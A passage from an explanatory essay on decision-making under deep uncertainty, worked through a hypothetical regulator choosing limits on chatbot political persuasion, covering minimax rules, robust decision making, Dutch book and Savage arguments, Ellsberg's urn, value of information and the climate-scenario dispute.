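He advises against reporting credences on such subjects, but he doesn't claim that people lack them. He makes an exception for speakers who explain that their number would change with a different view of Knightian uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasters publishing either, as long as they explain their methods and evidence. An analyst could satisfy all three by publishing the 4.6 per cent with its assumptions: that a familiar chatbot takes a side, that persuasion between people doubles the shift, and that equal distances within each range are equally likely. If she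 published only the word "unlikely", readers couldn't find the assumption they disagreed with.

### Having no number at all

Kay and Mervyn King go furthest, because they think the rational answer to many questions about the future is "I don't know". Kay would have decision-makers first ask what is going on, then pool what they know and form a "reference narrative", a realistic account of how they expect things to go. They would then choose a plan that can survive the events most likely to upset it. He doesn't expect this to be the best plan, since nobody can know which plan is best without probabilities.

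Kay borrows modularity and redundancy from engineering as ways to make plans resilient. Modularity means that one part can fail without bringing down the rest, and redundancy means keeping more capacity than seems necessary. He writes that before the financial crisis, banks treated both as signs of inefficiency and returned "surplus" capital to shareholders. Applied to persuasion, modularity might mean ensuring that people get political information from several independent chatbots and news sources, so that no single company could sway the whole population by changing one model. The regulator could see the value of this variety of sources without estimating how likely any company is to try.

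She can't prepare for everything she can imagine, so she would still have to decide which events her plan must survive. If she prepares only for realistic ones, she is already judging how likely they are. Roser argues in *Risk and uncertainty* that "realistic" just means "not highly improbable". Kay could answer that a rough comparison is enough, since she can consider a biased chatbot more likely than an alien landing without giving a number to either. But she can't use that comparison to decide whether to pay 6 units for safeguards. If she goes by expected loss, she has to judge whether the chance of "spreading" is above or below one in eleven. To avoid that judgement, she needs a different rule for choosing.

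## Choosing a policy without probabilities

Decision theorists have devised rules for choosing from a table of losses like the regulator's without estimating how likely each state is. The rules don't all select the same one of her three options. RAND researchers have also developed a way to search many simulated futures for the conditions in which a policy fails, which can help her even if she never settles on a rule.

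### Minimax loss, minimax regret and satisficing

Under minimax loss, the regulator chooses the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. The largest losses are 100 with no limit, 40 with the conditional limit and 25 with the strict cap, so she chooses the cap. Economists call the same rule maximin when the table lists gains instead of losses.

Under minimax regret, she compares each option with the best she could have done in the same state:

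regret = loss from the option − lowest loss available in that state

The lowest loss is 0 in the contained state, with no limit, and 25 in the spreading state, with the strict cap.

| Option | Regret if contained | Regret if spreading | Largest regret | Largest loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No limit | 0 | 75 | 75 | 100 |
| Conditional limit | 6 | 15 | 15 | 40 |
| Strict cap | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

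The regulator now chooses the conditional limit, because it can never leave her more than 15 units worse off than the best available choice. The rule behind this choice comes from the statistician L. J. Savage. According to Lempert and colleagues, he recommended it as a practical rule for groups that are vague about probabilities, provided everyone agrees that the largest loss under some option is acceptably small. Before relying on it, she should therefore check that people on both sides of the argument could accept a shortfall of 15 units.

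Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means accepting an option that is good enough. In Simon's version, a person sets a standard, looks at options one at a time and stops at the first that meets it. The regulator can see all her options at once, so she can set a ceiling on loss and rule out any option that might exceed it. A ceiling of 45 rules out having no limit but allows the conditional limit and the strict cap, so she needs another reason to choose between them. A ceiling of 30 would leave only the strict cap, and a ceiling of 20 would rule out every option.

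Minimax loss and minimax regret give different answers because only minimax regret counts wasted precaution against the cap. If the danger turns out to be small, the cap's loss is 19 units greater than the conditional limit's. This doesn't matter under minimax loss, because the cap's largest loss is still the lowest of the three. But if the cap's loss were below 20 units in both states, she would choose it under minimax regret too. A better estimate of what useful persuasion is worth could therefore settle the choice without anyone stating a probability.

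### When to guard against the worst case

Regulators may be drawn to something like minimax loss when a new technology could cause a catastrophe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein examines when they should use it. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, starts from three conditions that the philosopher John Rawls set for the rule:

- nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes;
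- the person choosing cares little about gains above the minimum she can guarantee herself;
- the options she rejects could lead to outcomes she could hardly accept.

Another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, illustrates them with a choice between two gambles. In one, you receive $100 or get shot. In the other, you receive $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, it makes sense to take the second gamble, because an extra $50 matters little compared with being shot.

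The choice about AI persuasion fits these conditions less well. A regulator who sets a strict cap gives up 25 units of useful persuasion even if the danger is small, and the people who would have benefited may care a great deal about that loss. Sunstein thinks this problem is common. Advice to remove a possible catastrophe is trivial when it means giving up almost nothing, and real disputes about regulation usually arise because precautions mean giving up something valuable.

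He suggests that regulators ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it. Compared with the conditional limit, the cap reduces the largest loss by 15 units but increases the loss in the contained state by 19, so the case for the cap is not strong. It would be much stronger if the largest loss under the conditional limit were 400 units instead of 40.

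Sunstein also warns that removing one worst case may create new risks or eliminate large benefits, including possible "miracles". Suppose the regulator adds a state missing from the original table, in which a dangerous epidemic breaks out and chatbots could persuade many hesitant people to get vaccinated. The losses in this state are 0 with no limit, 10 with the conditional limit and 60 with the strict cap. The cap's largest loss is now 60, while the conditional limit's is still 40, so under minimax loss she would switch from the cap to the conditional limit.

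Sunstein (2003) had made a similar argument in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* against strong versions of the principle, which call for regulation even without evidence that significant harm is likely. He objected that every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so the principle forbids them all. Minimax loss avoids this paralysis because one option normally has a smaller worst-case loss than the others, but the choice is only as good as the list of things that could go wrong under each option.

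Limited resources are a further problem. Sunstein imagines a society that faces perhaps 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and 20 lesser hazards, some of them extremely bad and 90 per cent likely. If it spends whatever it takes to remove even one catastrophe, it may have nothing left for the harms that are very likely to happen. An AI regulator has the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because staff who work on persuasion can't also work on cyberattacks or biological weapons.

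Sunstein still defends the rule in some cases. Many economists object that it makes sense only for people with infinite risk aversion. He replies that this objection depends on probabilities, which nobody has under Knightian uncertainty. He considers strong protection reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. A lasting one-point shift in opinion could decide a close election, but few people would put it in the same category as a catastrophic pandemic. His argument therefore supports the strict cap only if AI persuasion could lead to something much worse than the spreading state as described.

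### Exploratory modelling

The regulator needs a table of states and losses to use any of these rules. Her two states represent a continuous range of possible shifts, which depend on a chain of uncertain quantities. In exploratory modelling, analysts work with that chain directly.

The computer scientist Steven Bankes developed exploratory modeling at RAND. *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1993) defines it as the use of computational experiments to help people reason about systems with significant uncertainty. *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1992) explains the need for it with a fictional story. American military chiefs commission a combat simulation that includes everything that might affect a battle. The simulation grows to several million lines of code and needs hundreds of thousands of inputs, so analysts can run only a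 few cases and struggle to explain the results. The project eventually collapses, and work on a successor begins immediately.

Bankes blamed such failures on attempts to predict what nobody can predict. If analysts can't check a model against reality, they can learn from a single run only what follows from one set of assumptions. They can still learn a lot by running several simple models, instead of one enormous one, under many sets of assumptions. For example, they might find that one policy does better than the alternatives in every bad case they can construct. That is a reason to choose it even if they can't say how likely any of those cases is.

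Analysts run a Monte Carlo simulation to get a forecast, but in exploratory modelling they try to cover the whole range of inputs and see which inputs lead to which results.

### Robust decision making, step by step

Robust decision making (RDM) turns this kind of exploration into a procedure for choosing policies. Lempert and Popper describe it as a repeated exchange in which people propose strategies that might hold up across many futures and use a computer to challenge them. An analyst would work through these steps:

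1. Propose some policies. List the uncertain factors that the decision-maker can't control, the ways of measuring success, and one or more models that connect them.
2. Run every policy through the models with many combinations of values for the uncertain factors. Lempert and colleagues suggest anything from hundreds to millions of combinations.
3. Search the results for the conditions under which each policy fails. Practitioners call this scenario discovery.
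4. Revise the policies to cope with those conditions, and test them again.
5. Choose signposts, which are observations that would warn the decision-maker to change course, and plan what to do if they appear.

Lempert and colleagues call a policy robust if its regret is small across a wide range of plausible futures, judged by the different values of the people involved. They sometimes divide regret by the best result available, because falling $100 short matters more to someone who could have earned $200 than to someone who could have earned $1 million.

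*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early application by Robalino and Lempert, who asked whether governments should combine a carbon tax with subsidies for energy-efficient technology. They simulated a varied population whose energy decisions affected the economy, which in turn affected later decisions. Some inputs were well known, such as the pre-industrial concentration of carbon dioxide, while others had only a plausible range. There were too many combinations to test them all, so a search algorithm selected 1,611 to represent them, and the researchers then concentrated on the five inputs that mattered most.

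Robalino and Lempert found that the combined policy could outperform a tax alone if people's preferences varied and either the new technologies had increasing returns to scale or people could learn about them by adopting them. A government can investigate those conditions without first agreeing on a forecast of climate damage.

### Where having no limit fails

The persuasion chain is simple enough to search by hand. It calculates the lasting shift by multiplying a laboratory effect of 12.9 points by exposure, the laboratory-to-field discount, persistence and the share of the effect that rival messages don't cancel. We can say that a policy of no limit fails when the lasting shift reaches one point, where the spreading state begins.

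The analyst finds the lowest exposure at which that can happen by setting the other links to their highest values and solving for exposure. In the initial guesses, persistence is at most 0.6 and the other two links are at most 1, so exposure must be at least 1 ÷ (12.9 × 0.6), or about 13 per cent. She then does the same for each other link.

| Ranges used | Exposure | Persistence | Laboratory-to-field discount | Share not cancelled |
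|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Initial guesses | 13% | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Familiar chatbot, after measurement | 30% | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Same, with persuasion between people doubling the shift | 15% | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The shift can't reach one point if any link is below its minimum. It can still fall short when every link is above its minimum, because each minimum assumes that the other links are at their highest values. With the initial guesses, setting all four links to twice their minimums gives a shift of only about 0.3 points.

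After measurement, harm therefore requires four things to happen together: a familiar chatbot takes a side, it reaches nearly a third of the population or more, it keeps over two-thirds of its laboratory effect in ordinary use, and rival messages cancel less than a third of what remains. These conditions are much less demanding if people pass their new opinions on to others, which is another reason to study whether they do.

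On these figures, campaigns that have to start the conversation can't produce a one-point shift. The highest estimate of their effect is 0.03 points, so each persuaded person would have to persuade about 0.97 others on average for the total to reach one point. To prevent the spreading state, the regulator should therefore focus on the chatbots people already use.

She shouldn't read the share of failed runs as a probability. Suppose she uses the initial guesses and tests a low, middle and high value for each link, for a total of 81 runs. If the middle value is the arithmetic mean of the low and high values, 11 runs fail. If it is the geometric mean, only four fail. The minimums are the same in both cases, and they are the more useful result.

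### Revising the policy and setting signposts

Lempert and colleagues demonstrated their method on global sustainable development. None of the fixed strategies they tried was robust, so they turned to strategies that change as people learn more. The regulator could do the same by starting with the conditional limit and committing to switch to a strict cap if she sees the conditions for failure developing.

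Suppose monitoring adds 2 units to her loss and some harm occurs before she switches. Her loss might then be 8 in the contained state and 31 in the spreading state. The largest regret of this adaptive policy is 8, compared with 15 for the ordinary conditional limit. If the signposts failed and she never switched, she would lose 42 in the spreading state, a regret of 17. On these invented figures, trying to adapt is worthwhile even if it may not work.

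Some signposts are easier to observe than others. Surveys can track how many people get political information from chatbots, and auditors can test whether a popular chatbot has begun to favour one side. Field experiments could measure how much of the persuasive effect found in the laboratory remains in ordinary use. Measuring how long that effect lasts takes more time, and the effect of rival messages may be even harder to measure.

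The regulator would probably have to act on exposure and bias before she knew the rest. In the United States, 13 per cent of adults already get news from chatbots, close to the 15 per cent minimum in the last row of the table. That figure alone shouldn't trigger a cap, because the chain includes only people who use a chatbot that has taken a side. A sensible signpost would combine exposure and bias, such as an audit finding that a chatbot used by more than 15 per cent of adults consistently favours one party.

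Adaptation also takes time. A regulator who needs two years to pass a new rule might respond to her signposts too late, so she would do better to write the stricter rule in advance and specify what would bring it into force.

### Proposals for AI governance

Some researchers want to apply these ideas to AI companies' safety policies. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that the policies already use capability thresholds as triggers. But these triggers mostly concern a company's own models and tests. Mengesha argues that the policies control one company's releases well but are poor at helping society adapt when something goes wrong elsewhere.

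Mengesha proposes a public register of responses to possible crises. An independent panel would choose the scenarios, and AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for them. Each plan would state the trigger for action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. An organisation might also have to post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was met.

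Organisations could plan their responses to a scenario even if they disagree about probabilities. Two companies might disagree about how likely AI is to cause a lasting shift in opinion, but they could still say what they would do if, two months before an election, an audit found that a popular chatbot favoured one party. Their answers might reveal that each expected the other to act first.

Mengesha also explains why companies may resist publishing triggers. Doing so limits their freedom to change their minds under competitive pressure, and badly chosen triggers do damage, since false alarms weaken support for the system and missed warnings let harm build up. Triggers can also loosen protection if an adaptive policy responds to competitors as well as to danger. According to Mengesha, Anthropic has noted that it could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability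 threshold without them.

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* suggests the simpler test of writing a plausible scenario in which a proposed policy makes the world better. It argues that many proposals for managing advanced AI fail this test. A written scenario can include details that are hard to simulate, such as a minister who ignores a warning. But it covers only one future, and Lempert and colleagues argue that any small set of stories about the long term is bound to be wrong. Scenario writing seems most useful for finding new ways a policy could fail, which analysts can then vary systematically.

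There is little evidence yet that RDM leads to better long-run decisions. Mogensen and Thorstad observe that the method is too new for anyone to have seen the long-term effects of policies chosen with it. Existing studies cover how decision-makers use and view RDM's tools. Traditional forecasting has often failed under deep uncertainty, but this doesn't show that RDM works better than other alternatives.

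### Dependence on the list of options

Under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody would choose can change which of the other options is best. Suppose an official suggests a state-funded campaign that answers every political claim a chatbot makes. It would lose only 5 units in the spreading state, where there is a lot to correct, but 60 in the contained state, where the campaign itself would distort public debate. Adding it lowers the smallest available loss in the spreading state from 25 to 5, which raises the conditional limit's largest regret from 15 to 35. The cap's largest regret is still 25 and the campaign's is 60, so the regulator would reject the campaign but switch from the conditional limit to the cap because it was proposed.

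Mogensen and Thorstad regard this as a good reason not to define success by regret. They prefer a version of robust satisficing. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) describes robust satisficing as deciding what outcome would be good enough and then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. Mogensen and Thorstad would fix the standard in advance, so that it doesn't depend on which options are available. With a fixed ceiling of 45, the state-funded campaign fails the test in the contained state, and including it doesn't affect how the other options are judged.

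They defend this approach by comparing it with elections. Suppose each possible view of the future has a vote, and 60 per cent of the votes favour a carbon tax combined with a subsidy, while 40 per cent favour a tax alone. If someone splits the combined policy into two versions with different subsidies, each may get 30 per cent, and the tax alone wins. This can't happen if voters may approve of every policy that meets a fixed standard, since those who approve of one version will presumably approve of the other. A regulator who looked for the option that was best in the most futures could split the vote in the same way by drafting two similar versions of the conditional limit.

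Lempert and colleagues defend regret by arguing that decision-makers want to avoid choices that will look foolish in hindsight compared with the alternatives. That describes officials realistically, but the public has more reason to care about how much harm occurs. Mogensen and Thorstad add that regret is zero when nothing could have prevented a disaster, even though it is still a disaster. A fixed ceiling fits this view better, but somebody has to choose the number, and whether it is 30 or 45 determines whether the conditional limit is acceptable.

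### Dependence on the list of scenarios

The choice of scenarios can matter even more than the choice of options. Suppose a critic says that the spreading state includes a much worse possibility, in which a company uses a popular chatbot to keep its political allies in power indefinitely. The regulator adds this as a separate, severe state, with a loss of 1,000 with no limit, 400 with the conditional limit and 25 with the strict cap.

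| Option | Largest regret in the original two states | Regret in the severe state | Largest regret overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No limit | 75 | 975 | 975 |
| Conditional limit | 15 | 375 | 375 |
| Strict cap | 25 | 0 | 25 |

Under minimax regret, she now chooses the strict cap, and she would do so whether the chance of the severe state were one in ten or one in a billion. A less severe state would also make her switch to the cap, as long as the conditional limit lost more than 50 units in that state and the cap still lost 25. If she instead minimised expected loss, and the contained state were the only alternative to the severe one, she would prefer the cap to the conditional limit only if her credence in the severe state were above about 5 per cent.

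Anyone who can add a state to the table can therefore influence the decision. A supporter of strict limits will propose the severe state, and an opponent will propose the epidemic. Lempert and colleagues accept that minimax regret can overreact to very unlikely catastrophes and that people can manipulate it. They also call it potentially undemocratic, because a view counts equally whether one person holds it or a million do.

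Robust decision making (RDM) is designed to deal with these faults. Analysts should include doubtful futures at first, because leaving out one that matters is usually a worse mistake than including one that turns out to be impossible. They then examine the futures that change the choice of policy and remove any that prove implausible. RDM also doesn't require them to choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret. They can accept one that does badly in a few futures, as long as they tell decision-makers which ones.

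This is a good answer to careless or dishonest additions. The regulator could ask the critic how AI persuasion would keep a party in power, and whether the chain could produce a shift that large. With one conversation per person and no persuasion between people, the shift can't go much above 1.5 points, so the critic would have to rely on repeated conversations, strong social feedback or some influence other than a shift in opinion. Researchers could study each of these, and would probably learn more from that than from arguing over whether the severe state has a 2 or a 5 per cent chance.

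RDM's answer is weaker when the critic has a coherent story that nobody can refute. The regulator then has to decide whether the story is plausible enough to justify a cap that loses 25 units whatever happens. She can't decide this by counting the futures in which each policy does acceptably, because the count depends on how finely she divides them. Mogensen and Thorstad suspect that weighing the futures against one another in any way reintroduces probabilities.

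## The Bayesian case for keeping probabilities

Bayesians agree that weighing possible futures reintroduces probabilities. They conclude that analysts should state those probabilities openly and make them consistent with one another. Their best-known arguments are about bets and preferences in general, but they also make a practical argument about what each of the regulator's options implies.

### Bets that are sure to lose

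In the 1920s the philosopher Frank Ramsey pointed out that if someone's degrees of belief break the rules of probability, a bookmaker could offer them a set of bets that guarantees they lose money. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

Suppose researchers are about to test whether chatbots keep at least half of their laboratory effect in ordinary use. One ticket pays $1 if they do, and another pays $1 if they don't. An official has a credence of 0.51 in each result, so she considers 51 cents a fair price for either ticket. *Dutch Book Arguments*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the same numbers in an example of a guaranteed loss. A bookmaker sells her both tickets for $1.02, only one pays $1, and she loses two cents whatever the researchers find. If both her credences were 0.4, the bookmaker would instead buy the tickets from her for 80 cents and collect $1,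 so she would lose 20 cents.

Credences must also add up when one claim covers several others. Suppose the official gives a probability of 0.2 to an effect of 1 to 5 points, 0.1 to an effect above 5, and only 0.25 to an effect of at least 1. The bookmaker sells her the two narrower tickets for 30 cents in total and buys the broader one from her for 25. If the effect is at least 1 point, she collects $1 and owes $1, and if it is smaller, no ticket pays, so she loses five cents either way.

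The general theorem is that if a person's prices break the rules of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees her a loss. Conversely, Lehman and Kemeny separately proved in 1955 that if her prices obey the rules, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees her a loss.

One reply is that nobody has to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a bookmaker could take the other side of every bet, which would guarantee the official a gain. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this the "Czech Book" argument for being inconsistent. He answers it by assuming that people should accept bets that favor them as well as fair bets. Consistent people can then make a sure gain too, so inconsistency gives no special advantage and still exposes people to sure losses.

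The regulator has to choose something, but no opponent arranges her decisions so that she always loses. A government may come closest to a Dutch book when one office leaves chatbots unrestricted because it thinks a lasting shift is very unlikely, while another spends heavily to counter that shift because it thinks it is likely. Whatever the true risk, the government is then probably wasting money or accepting too much danger.

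A larger gap in the argument is its assumption that the official has a single price at which she would either buy or sell. She could refuse to pay more than 10 cents for a ticket and refuse to sell it for less than 30. As long as her other prices are consistent with these, the bookmaker cannot guarantee a profit. The Dutch book argument therefore shows that any precise credences she has must be consistent with each other, but not that she needs to have them.

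### Savage's theorem

L. J. Savage, the statistician behind minimax regret, also proved the best-known theorem in favour of probabilities. He started from preferences between options instead of fixed betting prices. If a person's preferences obey certain rules, she chooses as if she had one probability for every event and one number, a utility, for the value of every outcome. She ranks each option by its expected utility:

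expected utility = sum of (probability of each outcome × utility of that outcome)

The regulator calculates expected loss the same way, with harm in place of benefit. Only one set of probabilities fits the person's preferences, and the sets of utilities that fit them differ only in their zero point and the size of their unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

For cases with a finite number of outcomes, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) counts six axioms. In simplified form, they are:

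- Of any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them (completeness), and if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C (transitivity).
- When she compares two options, she ignores any state in which both have the same result (the sure-thing principle).
- If she would rather stake a small prize on rain than on snow, she would also rather stake a large prize on rain.
- Replacing one result of an option with a result she prefers makes the option better, unless she considers that result impossible.
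- She isn't indifferent between all outcomes.
- She can divide the possible states into events so unlikely that changing the result in any one of them wouldn't reverse a preference.

Savage could then turn preferences into numbers. Suppose the regulator would rather stake a prize on "spreading" than on four heads in a row, but would choose three heads in a row over "spreading". Her credence must be between 1/16 and 1/8 (6.25 and 12.5 per cent). She can narrow the range by comparing "spreading" with events that involve more tosses. The last axiom ensures that this process ends in a single number, and the sure-thing principle is the main reason the numbers add up as probabilities should.

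Critics mostly reject completeness or the sure-thing principle. Completeness requires the regulator to have an answer to every comparison, including whether "spreading" is more or less likely than an event with a 9 per cent chance. Theories that relax completeness allow her to say she can't rank the two. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose work Savage built on, thought it "very dubious" that completeness was a suitable idealisation, and Savage had doubts too.

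The sure-thing principle is harder to fault. Suppose the regulator's table gains a third state, in which an unrelated scandal destroys trust in chatbots and the loss is 60 units whatever she has chosen. Her choice doesn't affect that loss, so under the principle she should ignore it. But under minimax loss, it changes her preference. She used to prefer the strict cap to the conditional limit because its largest loss was 25 instead of 40. Now the largest loss under either option is 60, so the rule gives her no reason to prefer the cap.

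Minimax regret doesn't have this problem, because every option has zero regret in the new state. It violates the ordering axiom instead. When an official proposed the state-funded campaign, the regulator switched from the conditional limit to the cap, although neither had changed.

### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described a choice in which many reasonable people violate the sure-thing principle. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one ball at random. Each bet pays $100 if it wins and nothing otherwise.

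| Colours that win | Chance of winning |
|---|---:|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

People choose between red and black, and then between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". They frequently prefer red in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second. No probabilities fit both preferences. If they prefer red to black, red must be more likely than black. If they prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", then:

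P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides gives P(black) > P(red). The two choices differ only in that yellow loses under both bets in one and wins under both in the other, so the sure-thing principle requires people to ignore that difference.

On one reading, these people have made a mistake. Black is a bad bet if the urn holds few black balls, and "red or yellow" is a bad bet if it holds few yellow ones. But the urn can't be short of both, because the black and yellow balls total 60. Ellsberg reports that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa favoured the view that people need more practice in applying the axioms.

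Someone who doesn't know the proportions can also toss a fair coin to decide whether to bet on black or yellow. Their chance of winning is then one third, the same as for red, whatever the mix of black and yellow in the urn. Ellsberg acknowledged that people might choose differently if they could randomise in this way. But this works only because black and yellow pay the same prize, and the regulator's losses differ between the two states.

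Ellsberg thought the choices could be reasonable. In both cases people choose the bet whose chance they know. He argued that they consider the quality of their information as well as the likelihood and value of each outcome. They avoid what he called "ambiguity", which may arise when information is scarce, unreliable or conflicting. Minimizing the worst possible loss (the minimax rule) can't explain their choices, because every bet has the same best and worst results. Knight had expected people to treat an unknown mix of red and black balls as an even bet, but according to Ellsberg, most would rather bet on an urn they know to be half red and half black.

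Some people keep these choices even after they understand the conflict, which suggests that the choices are not simple slips. Savage had withdrawn his first answers to an earlier puzzle about known probabilities, after deciding that they were as mistaken as a logical contradiction. But when Ellsberg last tested him on the urns, Savage wanted to keep the choices that broke his own axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a 1968 study in which experienced business executives heard arguments for and against several principles of choice. They tended to correct breaches of transitivity but were much more likely to keep Ellsberg-style choices.

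The pattern may be weaker than these reports suggest. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, compared several explanations of how people choose in Ellsberg's bets and found that ambiguity aversion was only a secondary phenomenon. Even if most people did persist in their choices, they could be persisting in a mistake, so their persistence would show only that they weren't careless.

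The strict cap is the regulator's nearest equivalent to a bet on red, because she knows it loses 25 units in either state. If she dislikes ambiguity, she may choose the cap even when her best estimate of the probability favours the conditional limit.

### The probability behind each policy

The practical argument for probabilities starts from the regulator's table. If *p* is her credence in "spreading", the expected losses are:

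- no limit: 100*p*
- conditional limit: 6 + 34*p*
- strict cap: 25

Setting no limit is as good as the conditional limit when 100*p* = 6 + 34*p*, which makes *p* about 0.091. The conditional limit is as good as the strict cap when 6 + 34*p* = 25, which makes *p* about 0.559. Setting no limit is best when *p* is below 0.091, the conditional limit is best between 0.091 and 0.559, and the strict cap is best above 0.559.

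Anyone who imposes the cap acts as if the probability of "spreading" is above 0.559, so a minister who calls a lasting shift unlikely but still demands a cap needs to explain why. A minister who calls the probability unknowable and sets no limit also needs to explain why, because he is acting as if it is below one in eleven.

Break-even probabilities are useful even to people who don't want to start from a forecast. In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) look for a policy that does well under many assumptions, then work out how likely severe climate damage and high climate variability would have to be to justify abandoning it. Probabilities come in only at the end, when decision-makers judge whether those conditions are likely enough to justify the change. The regulator could likewise ask her experts whether "spreading"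 is more likely than one in eleven, without making them agree on a figure.

An implied probability need not be a belief, though. A regulator who follows minimax loss would choose the cap whatever the probability of "spreading", as long as it was above zero, and might not have assigned it a probability. Ellsberg made the same point about someone who is indifferent between betting on heads and on tails. She may think them equally likely, or she may be looking only at the worst result of each bet. An observer would have to see many more of her choices to tell which.

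The regulator may also disagree with the losses in the table. If she thinks the conditional limit would lose 80 units instead of 40 in the spreading state, the cap is best at any probability above about 0.26. The implied probability also depends on which options she has. If the law allowed only no limit or a strict cap, she would choose the cap at any probability above 0.25.

Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, raises a more general problem. Dutch book arguments and theorems like Savage's rely on a link between what people believe and what they prefer, and it isn't clear that preferences have anything to do with whether a belief is justified. The 0.559 is best understood as a challenge to supporters of the cap. They can accept the probability, dispute the losses or defend a different rule, but they should say which.

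### What research is worth

Before choosing a limit, the regulator could pay for research. With a credence of 0.2 in "spreading", her best choice is the conditional limit, which has an expected loss of 12.8. If she could learn the true state first, she would set no limit in the contained state and lose nothing, or impose the cap in the spreading state and lose 25, for an expected loss of 0.2 × 25 = 5. Perfect information is therefore worth 12.8 − 5 = 7.8 units to her.

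| Credence in "spreading" | Lowest expected loss now | Expected loss if she learns the state first | Value of perfect information |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | 5.0 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 0.2 | 12.8 | 5.0 | 7.8 |
| 0.559 | 25.0 | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| 0.7 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 7.5 |

Real studies are less reliable. Suppose a field study would raise an alarm 80 per cent of the time in the spreading state and 10 per cent of the time in the contained state. An alarm would raise her credence from 0.2 to 0.67, and she would impose the cap. Without an alarm, her credence would fall to 0.05, and she would set no limit. Her expected loss with the study would be 10, so the study would be worth 2.8 units before subtracting its cost and any harm done while she waits.

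A study that can't change her choice is worth nothing for this decision, however much she learns from it. For example, if the results could only move her credence to 0.12 or 0.4, she would choose the conditional limit either way.

It is hard to value research using decision rules that leave out probabilities. With the cap, the regulator's largest possible loss is 25. It would still be 25 if she learned the true state before choosing, because that state might be "spreading". Under minimax loss, she would therefore pay nothing even for perfect information.

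Minimax regret would lead her to pay too much for perfect information. The conditional limit has a largest regret of 15 units, whereas if she bought the information, her only regret would be its price. So she would pay up to 15 units for information worth at most about 11, whatever her credence.

Robust decision making is better for identifying what to study, but the regulator can't use it to work out whether a field experiment is worth 2 units or 10. Lempert and Nakicenovic's team worries, conversely, that focusing on producing probabilities may draw research away from information that would help people build robust strategies. That could happen in persuasion research if analysts spent years refining one overall probability and never tested how well disclosure notices work. But value-of-information calculations also apply to research on policies, so the danger comes more from studying the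 wrong question than from using probabilities.

### The dispute over climate scenarios

Climate scientists have had much the same argument about scenarios. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse-gas emissions in the 21st century. It used six models and many assumptions about what drives emissions, and declined to say how likely any scenario was.

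In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, Schneider (2001) argued that people who want to combat global warming must first assess how likely it is. Two months later, in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) answered that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely.

According to the IPCC (2007), Schneider's side argued that if experts didn't supply probabilities, decision-makers would make up their own, without the established techniques for controlling bias. The other side thought experts' probabilities might misrepresent the uncertainty when the models were in dispute. Lempert and colleagues added that decision-makers tend to believe the probabilities that suit their values and priorities. They also warned that people mistake any published distribution for a true measure of what will happen.

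The history of a later scenario, RCP8.5, supports Schneider's prediction. Carbon Brief's *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario* explains that RCP8.5's developers intended it as a very high case, at the 90th percentile of the scenarios then available for a world without climate policy. They attached no likelihood to it, but others came to treat it as "business as usual". Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, told researchers and policymakers to stop presenting this worst case as the most likely outcome.

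Other researchers defended the scenario. *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) found that the scenario matched total historical emissions to within 1 per cent and was also the best match to mid-century under current and stated policies. The two sides were partly answering different questions, because a scenario that is a good guide to the next few decades can still be a poor guide to 2100.

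In April 2026, *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill et al., 2026) set out new emissions scenarios with a lower maximum. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) report that the project's team now considers the old high emissions "implausible" because of the cost of renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emission trends. The US president responded that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong, although the developers of the old high-emissions scenario had never presented it as a forecast.

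The World Climate Research Programme's *cmip7 scenarios explainer* notes that even with the lower maximum, warming could exceed 4°C by 2100 because of uncertainty about how the climate responds to emissions.

"Implausible" is a judgement of likelihood, so refusing to assign probabilities in 2001 only postponed the question. Numbers published then might still have been poor, because they would have depended on the future price of renewable energy and on climate policies that the warnings may have encouraged. An analyst who publishes a spreading scenario for AI persuasion should expect some readers to treat it as a forecast. She can discourage this by saying roughly how likely she thinks the scenario is, or at least that it is extreme.

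### Consistent credences can still be wrong

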